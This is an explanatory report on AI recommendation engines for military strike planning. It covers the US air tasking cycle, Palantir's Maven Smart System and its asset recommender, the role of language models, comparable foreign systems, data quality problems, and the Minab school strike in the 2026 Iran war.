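# AI recommendation engines for military strike planning: ranking targets and assigning aircraft, weapons, bases and tankers

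## From a commander's aims to aircraft over a target

An AI recommendation engine for strike planning is software that ranks possible targets by a commander's priorities and proposes which aircraft, weapons, bases and tankers to assign to each. Military staffs have long done this work themselves. U.S. staffs use a fixed daily routine called the joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into one day's flying orders and nominally takes 72 hours.

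Planning strikes is hard because the resources depend on one another. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a cycle that routinely handles hundreds of targets. For each one, planners choose a weapon that suits the target and the damage wanted, then an aircraft that can carry the weapon through the air defences on the way, then a crew. Many missions also need escorts, jamming aircraft, surveillance or a rescue team on call. The aircraft need tankers (aircraft that refuel others in flight), and the tankers need their own schedule. Planners often can't give every target its best match, because two missions need the same aircraft or tanker at the same hour. They then revise the assignments until they have a plan that the force can fly.

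### The 72-hour cycle

US doctrine divides the cycle into six stages. Planners count down to execution, the start of the 24-hour period in which the aircraft fly.

| Stage | Hours before execution | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | The overall commander's aims; results of earlier attacks | Air operations directive |
| 2. Target development | 60 to 36 | The directive; target nominations from land, sea, air and special forces | Prioritised target list |
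| 3. Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | The target list; the sorties each force offers | Master air attack plan, at about 24 hours |
| 4. Order production | 18 to 12 | The attack plan | Air tasking order, special instructions, airspace control order |
| 5. Execution | 0, for 24 hours | The orders | Flown missions and mission reports |
| 6. Assessment | During and after | Mission reports, imagery, other intelligence | Damage assessments and advice for later cycles |

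The joint force commander runs the whole operation, and the air component commander runs the air effort within it. In the first stage, the joint force commander decides how much of the air effort should go to each purpose, as a ranking or as percentages. Doctrine calls this decision apportionment. The air component commander's staff then writes the air operations directive, which lists the day's tactical tasks in order of priority. Every later stage of the cycle refers back to that list.

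During the second stage, the various forces nominate the targets they want attacked. A targeting team in the air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and controls the flying, checks each nomination against the directive's tasks and merges them into one draft list. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019), the team normally draws a "cut line" below the targets that the expected aircraft and weapons can probably reach that day. If the force can attack only two of three targets, the order of the first two may matter little, but swapping the second and third changes which target is left alone. The joint force commander, or a board acting for the commander, approves the result, and the prioritised target list is fixed at 36 hours.

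The third stage has two halves, which overlap in practice. In weaponeering, planners work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the wanted effect on a target. The choice depends on the purpose as well as the target. Putting a building out of use for a few days may take a different weapon from destroying its contents. The planners also choose aimpoints and fuses, estimate the chance of success and note the danger to anything nearby. They rarely know three days ahead exactly which aircraft will be fit to fly, so flying units promise a set number of sorties a day, each with a general-purpose weapon load, and the planners draw on that stock. If a target needs something unusual, the operations centre and the unit work it out in a round of calls.

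The next stage is allocation. About 36 hours before execution, each force reports how many sorties it can offer and what support it needs from others. The planners divide the available aircraft, crews and weapons among the day's missions, put the missions in sequence, and add refuelling, reconnaissance and the suppression of enemy air defences. This produces the master air attack plan, which the air component commander approves about 24 hours before execution.

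The fourth stage adds the details pilots need to carry out that plan. It produces the air tasking order, which gives each mission its aircraft, call sign, target location, time on target and radio frequencies. The order also lists the tanker each aircraft will meet, the meeting place and the amount of fuel. Two companion documents contain special instructions on procedure and the rules for using the airspace. The order goes out 12 hours before the plan takes effect, which gives units time to prepare.

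During execution, the air component commander can still redirect aircraft, even in flight. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, whoever diverts an aircraft must check that its weapons and fuses suit the new target. Assessment takes place while missions are being flown and informs the next target lists.

A new cycle starts every day, so several run at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), in their manual on joint targeting, count at least five tasking orders in progress at any time: one being assessed, one being carried out, one being produced for tomorrow, one in target listing and attack planning, and one at the guidance stage. An aircraft moved forward into tomorrow's order may therefore be missing from the order for the day after.

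### Why three days, and why late changes spread

The 72-hour figure is a flexible convention. *Joint Air Operations* allows for planning cycles of 72 to 96 hours, and the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle* leaves the length to local commanders and the needs of the theatre. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the timeline to the Vietnam War and find it nearly unchanged in a 2024 Air Force manual, where strategy planning begins even earlier, at 108 hours.

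According to the Air Force text, planning takes this long because the staff needs time to judge how the operation is going, anticipate the enemy, adjust the strategy and fit in what every part of the force requires. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put more weight on the complexity of the planning and on poor tools. They report that in recent practice staffs did most of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, with different commands holding different versions. Both explanations can be true, but they differ in how much time they imply software could save. Better software can shorten the time spent copying, matching and checking, but it does much less to shorten the time commanders spend arguing over what they want.

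The CSET study still predicts large time savings. It infers from a 2005 Air Force Institute of Technology study that allocation and scheduling take 12 to 18 hours, and suggests that software that does not yet exist could produce a schedule in minutes, with a few hours for review and revision. The study also refers to speeding up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. That figure is the sum of the lengths of stages two, three and four, but the stages overlap and together take 48 hours, from hour 60 to hour 12.

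The cycle is weakest at handling late changes, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Tomorrow's plan sends two aircraft from a northern base to target A and two from a southern base to target B. Target C is planned for the day after. One tanker carries 40 units of fuel for refuelling, 10 for each of the four aircraft, and one pair of escorts covers the attack on A, then the attack on B. Twenty hours before execution, the commander asks for C to be attacked tomorrow and is willing to delay B.

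Replacing B with C also changes the aircraft, base and timing for target A, even though A's rank stays the same. Only the northern base stocks the weapon that C requires, so the northern pair must go to C and the southern pair must take over A. C is also farther away, and each aircraft bound for it needs 14 units of fuel from the tanker. The northern pair needs 28 units and the southern pair still needs 20, for a total of 48, but the tanker has only 40. The planners must now find a second tanker, take one from another mission, or send fewer aircraft. The escorts need new times and a new route, and every changed mission needs new entries in the tasking order.

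With hundreds of targets, the staff can follow such a chain by hand in the time left only in the simplest cases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider allocation the biggest obstacle to adding targets after the list has closed.

One of the two saw the consequences during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the operation, repeatedly found that a couple of dozen targets already on file had become more important. He wanted them to replace targets that now mattered less in the next day's order or the one after, but he had to wait three or four days. This is one witness's recollection, published 23 years later, and it doesn't measure the effects of the delay. It does show that the cycle can't respond in time when priorities change among known targets and the change is too large to improvise.

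### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting covers attacks that go through the planning cycle. Dynamic targeting is a faster route for targets that appear, or that someone selects, too late for that cycle. The distinction depends on time, so planners can handle most mobile targets deliberately if they know of them early enough, while a fixed target that turns up late calls for dynamic targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against the common mistake of thinking that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for vehicles.

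For dynamic attacks, the operations centre keeps a small number of aircraft on call or diverts others from their missions. Under the Joint Chiefs' targeting manual, when a new target comes up, the director of the operations centre advises whether to put off a scheduled target to attack it, and which one. This works for a handful of targets, but Franks's couple of dozen were too many for the aircraft on call and came too late for the plan.

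A different complaint arose in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, where officers found deliberate targeting unresponsive. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting* (Beckett, 2020), a student paper at the US Air War College, drew on interviews with five officers who knew the process at first hand, four of whom made this complaint. One recalled waiting weeks for higher headquarters to approve the weaponeering, and another counted at least seven bodies that had to vet a target. The strike cell at the US embassy in Baghdad eventually devised its own procedure outside joint doctrine, called "Planned Dynamic", which could lead to a strike in as little as three hours.

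Five interviews are limited evidence, but the causes Beckett identifies deserve attention: too few people to process the intelligence, too few surveillance aircraft, and repeated vetting. None of these is a problem of matching aircraft to targets. An engine that allocated the force in seconds would have helped Franks in 2003 much more than it would have helped the embassy strike cell, which had to wait for approval to strike its targets.

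### Where a recommendation engine fits

Air planners have used computers for decades. Their main program is the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS). Lockheed Martin developed it in the late 1990s to replace an earlier planning system, and it reached the US air operations centre for the Middle East in 2000–2001. Staff use it to run the cycle and to generate the tasking order and its companion documents from the attack plan. The Air Force has since added or tested newer tools, some with AI components, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found none that appeared to manage the whole cycle as a modern decision-support system would.

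A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes options to a person who is meant to decide. The CSET authors note that the literature has no single agreed definition, and they offer their own for the AI-enabled kind, which must perform all of six functions:

- Ingest: take in data of many kinds, from imagery and intelligence reports to the state of friendly units, and connect them in a store that stays up to date.
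- Generate: draw from that store the information and suggestions that suit a particular user's job.
- Enable: let users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- Automate: carry out routine steps that follow a decision, as the Army's Maven Smart System does when it passes fire orders to artillery units after a person has approved them.
- Share: give other authorised users the same picture, with restricted material filtered out.
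- Interface: exchange data directly with existing military systems, so that nobody has to retype it.

Most of this list concerns handling information. A system could do five of the six things very well without recommending which target to attack first. The recommendation engine belongs to the second function. It scores and ranks options, which here are pairings of targets with strike assets. A strike asset is anything that can deliver or directly support an attack, such as an aircraft, a missile unit, a weapon or a tanker.

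A recommendation engine could help at two points in the tasking cycle. In the second stage, it could rank the nominated targets by the priorities in the air operations directive. In the allocation half of the third stage, it could propose which assets go to which targets and when. The CSET study expresses more confidence in allocation, which it calls "ideally suited" to software because parcel companies solve a similar scheduling problem every day. For the target list, it chiefly proposes a shared, current database with tools that help staff build the ranking. Weaponeering comes between these two steps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to perform it reliably, and would have software gather the facts and leave the judgement to experienced planners.

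People discussing military AI often confuse recommendation engines with two other kinds of software. One is image recognition, which classifies what appears in data from cameras, radar or other sensors, for instance as a vehicle or a person. Militaries have worked on it since the 1970s. Its output may become an entry on a target list after people have checked and developed it. The recommendation engine starts from that list and doesn't check the entries, so if an analyst or a classifier has wrongly identified a building as a command post, the engine will rank it and assign it a pair of aircraft like any other target.

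The other kind of software is built into the weapon. Beckett's examples include the British Brimstone missile, which can identify, track and strike vehicles on its own, and ship-mounted guns such as the Phalanx. This software acts in the last moments of an attack, on what its own sensors detect. A recommendation engine in the tasking cycle proposes a plan a day or more before the aircraft fly, and planners, commanders and aircrew all handle that plan before anyone releases a weapon.

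## The systems that make these recommendations

The best publicly documented recommendation engine is part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 with image recognition for drone video. It now covers most of the work between spotting a target and checking the damage after an attack. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs a whole theatre of operations) was using it by March 2026.

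The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It draws on news reports, public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed people involved in the program. The account therefore depends heavily on people who built, sold or bought the software. For example, CSIS estimates that Maven now has about 80,000 users by taking a reported figure of more than 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months.

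### Data and display

Maven brings together data that staffs used to look up in separate systems. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's book. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data includes drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. Image-recognition models search the video and put a yellow box around each possible target.

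To recommend a strike asset, the software also needs data on its own side's forces. Without current readiness data, it could propose an aircraft that isn't fit to fly. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relays an October 2026 report by DefenseScoop, lists troop records, logistics and supply-chain status among the data that Maven combines. But a month earlier, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had said the department was still working to include force readiness and the supply chain, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Both accounts can be true if some commands have connected more of this data than others.

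Users work with two main displays. One is a map with layers of data, and the other resembles a project-management board, with targets moving from column to column as staff deal with them. This description comes from Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay by Kevin Baker, who pieced it together from product demonstrations, conference talks and training material for military users.

### The recommender

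Maven's "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes strike assets, weighing factors such as which weapon best suits the target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks candidate assets for a strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user can compare the candidates by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to the Artificial Bureaucracy essay, once the user picks one, the software either sends the package to an officer for approval or moves it to execution, depending on who is using it.

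The three measures can point to different assets, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a commander wants target C attacked at once, and two pairs of aircraft carry the right weapon:

| | Time to strike | Distance to C | Tanker fuel for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair already in the air | 20 minutes | 180 km | 36 units |
| Pair on the ground | 55 minutes | 450 km | 28 units |

The airborne pair is closer and faster, but it has already burned much of its fuel and needs more from the tanker. If the engine weighs fuel against other factors, it will probably rank that pair first. But if the only available tanker has 30 units left, the airborne pair can't do the job and the engine should rule it out. Someone has to set which rule the software applies and how many minutes a unit of fuel is worth. The public descriptions of Maven don't give its formula or weights.

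They also leave unclear whether the recommender evaluates several targets together. If the airborne pair was on its way to target A, diverting it to C leaves A without an attack. An engine that scores assets for one target at a time will not account for that effect unless its designers included it.

### The demonstration of March 2026

Stanley, whose full title is chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, showed the recommender at work on 12 March 2026 at AIPCon 9, a Palantir conference. Two secondary accounts cover his talk in detail: Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military wage* (2026), which is a blog's copy of a Business Insider report, and Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial transcript with notes on what the screen showed. The sequence ran as follows:

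1. Stanley began with a map that combined satellite imagery with other feeds, including flight tracking, and narrowed the possible targets to one car in a parking lot.
2. With three mouse clicks he turned the detection into an entry in the targeting workflow.
3. The entry went onto a board on which each column stands for a different decision process. Flecto's notes give the columns as deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete.
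4. The software generated courses of action, meaning complete proposals for carrying out the strike, and identified what it rated the best asset. This was a heavy machine gun mounted on a Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle.
5. Once the user has selected an option, Stanley explained, the same system can put it into action. The presentation included combat footage of a strike.

According to Flecto's notes, the user could configure the criteria for the fourth step, including weapon match, time to target, fuel and munitions, and the top match had a time to target of 4 minutes 23 seconds. These notes appear to be machine-generated, so the exact labels and figures may be wrong. The main steps come from Stanley's own description.

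He said the same work used to take hours and involved eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. Much of the time saved must therefore come from joining the systems, and the demonstration can't show how much the recommender contributed. In the transcript, Stanley said of the earlier delays that "the real issue isn't AI. The real issue is workflow."

The demonstration was also much easier than planning a day of air attacks. It involved one target and a Stryker ground vehicle a few minutes away. The Stryker needed no tanker, escort or airfield, and it wasn't needed for anything else.

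The nearest public example involving an aircraft appears in Rozouvan's *Special Report*, written for the defence publisher Janes in 2026. A Palantir representative told Janes that the company's platform had sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and that the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. This example concerns how an order reaches an aircraft that someone has already chosen, and Palantir is its only source.

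### What the language models add

Palantir connects large language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask it questions in ordinary language, analyse documents and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of image-recognition results, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. An unnamed official at the same agency told her that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats both figures without giving a measurement to support them.

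Whether a language model helps choose the strike asset is disputed. The Artificial Bureaucracy essay argues that no language model detects targets or pairs weapons with them, and that Palantir added the models in late 2024, years after the core system was working. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, similarly describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as helping to coordinate Maven's other components without directly recommending targets.

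A Pentagon spokesperson gave a somewhat broader description in May 2026, telling Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*) that Maven can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action. Such a draft could well name an aircraft and a weapon. Most likely, an older, separate component ranks the assets, while language models can write proposals that draw on its results or suggest something else. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) goes further, reporting that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to rank target lists by strategic importance.

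By October 2026, several companies supplied the language models. Claude had filled the role from November 2024, when Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership, until the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS on 11 October that the replacement was already complete. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that Sankar named xAI, OpenAI and Google as suppliers, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Application developers choose among them.

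Two weeks earlier, Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei and AI in the hands of the* (2026) had named only OpenAI as the replacement in Maven. Sankar's list is more reliable because he is closer to the system and spoke later, although his company benefits if customers believe they can switch models freely. His list also covers the whole department, and some of those models may not run on the secret networks where staffs plan strikes.

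Sankar added that the change had no operational impact. That is consistent with the asset recommender not depending on a language model, but doesn't prove it. The switch may not have been easy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who was responsible for it, said in 2026 that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work, although the Artificial Bureaucracy essay says replacing one model with another is often a simple configuration change.

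### The war with Iran

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by a White House count of 8 April, more than 13,000 in 38 days. Klare reports that the count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

The first day's total of 1,000 targets was exceptional. The full campaign averages about 340 targets a day, which fits the rate of 300 to 500 that *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), an article for the news agency AFP, gives for the period after the first three weeks. The United States chose when to start, so planners could prepare the opening attacks in advance. The first-day total reflects that preparation and the size of the force as well as the speed of the software.

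Officials have linked Maven to the campaign in general terms. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools were helping his staff sift through large amounts of data in seconds. In May Stanley told a conference that the operation "leveraged" Maven to conduct strike missions against 13,000 targets. Defense officials also credited Maven with helping to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, which relays a Defense News report. In these statements, no official mentioned the asset recommender or said how many missions had used its proposals for the aircraft, base or tanker.

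The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war but released usage figures. Month on month, use of Maven rose by 89 per cent on classified networks and by 38 per cent on unclassified ones. Peak daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425 per cent and at one point reached about 20 billion. The token figures show that staffs relied heavily on language models, but they provide very little information about a component that compares flying times and fuel.

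Reporters and researchers have filled in the rest, with varying degrees of caution:

- Pigman notes that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, then writes that "it can be assumed" that its speed played a central role.
- Business Insider had not independently confirmed that the military used Maven in the operation at all when it covered Stanley's demonstration, as Awesome Capital's copy of the report shows.
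- Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites reports that Maven supplied targeting information but considers it unclear exactly how US forces used it.
- RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, lists matching assets to targets among the tasks that Maven's tools support. It attributes the pace in Iran to AI only with the word "seemingly".
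- CSIS states as fact that Maven helped to strike the first day's targets and calls the number a tenfold increase over what was possible before, without explaining how it arrived at the earlier limit.

Klare makes the most specific claim about the recommender. By his account, Stanley told the Palantir conference that Maven, as used in Iran, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions. In Flecto's transcript of the talk, Stanley describes the choice of asset in general terms and doesn't mention Iran. The transcript is unofficial and may be incomplete, but it suggests that Klare mistook a product demonstration for a description of the war.

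In October, Sankar claimed that planning 1,000 strikes to be carried out in one day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. If each of the 50 worked ten eight-hour days, that's a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. Stan's report includes no measurement to support the claim, and it's unclear whether the four hours cover tankers, escorts and airspace or only pairing targets with weapons.

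The speed of target nomination probably did not limit the campaign. Sandboxx credits Maven with nominating up to 1,000 targets an hour, although the Artificial Bureaucracy essay describes 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as a goal that the Army had set by 2024. At that rate, the software could have listed all 13,000 targets in 13 hours. The attacks took 38 days, so their pace must have depended on aircraft, munitions, checking or the commanders' own choices. Stanley said in September that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, according to Defense One.

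### Israeli, Ukrainian and NATO systems

Israel's Fire Factory is closer to an air-planning engine than anything officials have shown of Maven. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that it takes targets the military has approved, calculates munition loads, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. Those tasks correspond to much of the third stage of the US cycle, weaponeering and allocation, and a schedule has to cover many targets at once. Bloomberg based its description on Israeli officials' accounts and didn't explain how the software resolves conflicts between missions. Two better-known Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, are used earlier in the process to propose what or whom to attack.

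Ukraine's best-known allocation software, GIS Arta, serves artillery. Press reports in 2022 compared it to a ride-hailing app because it takes a target's position from observers or drones and helps pass the job to guns that can reach it. Ukraine's Delta system, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco of CSET include among foreign decision-support systems, mainly gives users a shared picture of the battlefield. Allocating guns is easier than allocating aircraft. A gun has to be in range, ready to fire and stocked with the right shells, but it doesn't need a tanker or an escort. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also consider the air tasking cycle significantly more complex than the Army's targeting process, in which Maven proved effective. Success with artillery is therefore only limited evidence that such software would work for air planning.

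NATO bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the part of the alliance that runs its military operations. NATO's communications agency and Palantir completed the deal on 25 March 2025 and planned to have the system in use within 30 days, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. The purchase shows that the platform has spread beyond the United States, but not that NATO's version includes the asset recommender or that NATO staffs use it.

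### The US Air Force's own tools

The Air Force is developing the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS) to replace TBMCS, its ageing planning software. Kessel Run is the service's in-house software team. The suite runs in the cloud, and selected air operations centres already have it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco believe it is the only one of the newer tools that exchanges live data with working operations centres.

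Other tools each handle part of the planning. BAE Systems' Air Tasking Order Planning System helps staff build the attack plan and produce the daily orders. Puckboard schedules crews, and ARTIV plans airlift. The Intelligent Pairing Assistant matches requests for intelligence with the surveillance assets that could collect it. This is the same kind of task as pairing targets with bombers, except that a poor match wastes a flight rather than destroying the wrong building.

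As of October 2026, public evidence supports CSET's July finding that no Air Force tool manages the whole air tasking cycle. Later announcements about Maven concern wider access and new kinds of data. For example, The Vanguard USA reports that the Marine Corps extended accounts to all levels of its organisation from 1 October. Two statements from Palantir suggest otherwise. Its unpublished documents list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities, and Sankar's four-hour claim implies software that can plan a very large day of strikes. Neither describes a system that starts from the commander's guidance, resolves competing demands for aircraft and tankers, and produces an air tasking order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that secrecy and the rapid spread of new tools limited what they could find, so such a system may exist without public knowledge.

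## The data the engine needs, and what happens when it is wrong

A recommendation engine needs data about the targets and about the force that would attack them. Different organisations hold these two kinds of data, which go out of date at very different speeds.

| Data | Who holds it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Target: location and function | The Defense Intelligence Agency's target database; the command planning the attack works out exact coordinates | The site gets a new use, or someone divides or rebuilds it |
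| Target: date of last check | The same database | Analysts look at the site again but don't update the record |
| Target: no-strike status | The theatre command's no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack | A school or clinic opens, or staff use an old copy of the list |
| Target: expected civilian presence | Intelligence staff and specialists in civilian harm | People come and go by the hour, and fighting drives them elsewhere |
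| Own force: airworthy aircraft and their loaded weapons | Squadrons and their ground crews | An inspection finds a fault, or a crew changes the load |
| Own force: crew qualifications | Squadrons | A qualification lapses, or a pilot falls ill |
| Own force: weapon stocks by base | Bases and depots | Missions use up stock, and deliveries arrive |
| Own force: fuel and tankers | Bases and tanker units | Other missions claim the same fuel or the same tanker |

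### Data on one's own forces

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco of CSET conclude that data on a military's own forces is a bigger obstacle to an air-planning engine than the software. The scheduling methods exist, although adapting them for the military would take significant work. Parcel companies can use them because they collect live data on their vehicles, warehouses and workers in one place. The US Air Force has no equivalent, because squadrons and ground crews keep this information in their own spreadsheets and files and often treat it as local paperwork.

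The CSET study gives the example of a target that requires four JASSM-ERs, long-range missiles that only specially qualified aircrew may use. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, which appears to meet the requirement. But only the squadron knows whether the pilots are currently qualified. If one of them isn't, the pair can deliver only two missiles, and if neither is, none.

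Someone has to decide how the engine handles the missing information. If it assumes that pilots are qualified, the plan may fail when it reaches the squadron. If it assumes that they aren't, it passes over aircraft that could have flown. It can also mark the match as unconfirmed so that a planner calls the squadron, which is the safest option but uses up some of the time the software saved. The CSET paper lists similar last-minute questions from its authors' experience. For example, if half of a ship's launch cells are out of order, planners need to know which types of Tomahawk cruise missile remain in the working ones.

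A single wrong number can upset several assignments. In the earlier example with invented targets, planners sent the northern pair of aircraft to target C because only the northern base stocks the right weapon. They moved the southern pair to A and put off B. Suppose the northern base's stock sheet is a day old, and the ground crew discovers two hours before take-off that the weapons are gone. C then goes unattacked, and B probably does too, because there is no time to restore the original plan, which had enough aircraft and weapons for both A and B.

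According to the CSET study, the obstacle to sharing this data is mainly bureaucratic. Units worry that outsiders will misread their data or find errors in it. A Pentagon review called for common data standards about twenty years ago, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to share their data. In the years between, the military made significant progress in sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units, but relatively little in sharing data on stocks, aircraft status and crew qualifications.

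CSET's conclusion comes from two case studies, and nobody has tested it by building the engine. Maven's progress supports it, since the Pentagon was still working to add readiness and supply data in September 2026. But connecting the data won't make it accurate. Army units already report their fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and CSET notes that these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

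Pilots and ground crews usually catch errors in own-force data before take-off, because pilots know which weapons they are qualified to fire and ground crews can see when a weapon is out of stock. Planners rarely have such direct knowledge of a building in another country, so an error in a target record can remain uncorrected until the attack.

### How an old copy returns a protected site to the list

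A shared drive should let everyone edit one master copy of the target list, but secrecy rules and poor communications often force commands to edit separate copies and reconcile them later. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that an obsolete copy of the target list or the no-strike list can lead to civilian harm or even an attack on one's own side. With the three invented targets, it could happen like this:

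1. At 08:00 two commands hold the same list, with targets A, B and C.
2. At 10:00 an analyst at the first command learns that B is now a clinic. She deletes B from the target list and adds it to the no-strike list.
3. The second command uses a separate network and doesn't receive the change. At 14:00 one of its planners corrects the coordinates of C and sends back the whole file.
4. Staff at the first command merge the two files. The second file is newer and contains B, so they assume that someone left B out by accident and restore it.
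5. An officer checks the merged list against the no-strike list, but uses a copy from 08:00. B passes the check.

The weak point is the deletion in the second step, because afterwards nobody can tell whether B's row was deleted or never entered. A safer system would keep the row and mark it as protected, with the reason, the date and the analyst's name. It would also run the final check against the live no-strike list. Both measures still depend on someone noticing the clinic and recording it where the planners will see it.

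### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports that two missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

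The site's history is well documented, largely because satellite images of it are public. The school building once stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates a new wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also finds that the building was converted more than a decade ago. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

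Planners could have identified the school from public information. It had its own website, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard. Online maps labelled it as a school, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

The US target record still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Human Rights Watch, citing The New York Times, reports that officers at US Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

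An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database. The information never reached commanders. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says the analyst's note identified the site as a school, while the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications. If the note recorded new walls but not the site's new use, someone would still have had to work out what the walls meant.

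The main database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency plans to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the replacement is years late. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to the main one. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. When asked about the flaws and the delay, a Defense Intelligence Agency spokesperson discussed only how thoroughly the agency's analysts work.

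Old imagery doesn't fully explain the error. According to The Decoder, planners used seven-year-old pictures, which would date them to about 2019. By then the dividing wall and the play markings had been visible for at least a year. If the pictures were clear enough, they could have raised doubts for anyone checking whether the site was still military. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

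US doctrine includes an optional step for finding such errors, called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it formally vetted them. A rule making vetting compulsory might have prevented the strike if the command skipped this step, but would have made no difference if the command vetted the site and still missed the school.

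The officials also said that the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets, and that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but are not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about this target.

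In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a failure it described as going "beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians. The mission's report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

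### What is and isn't known about the role of AI

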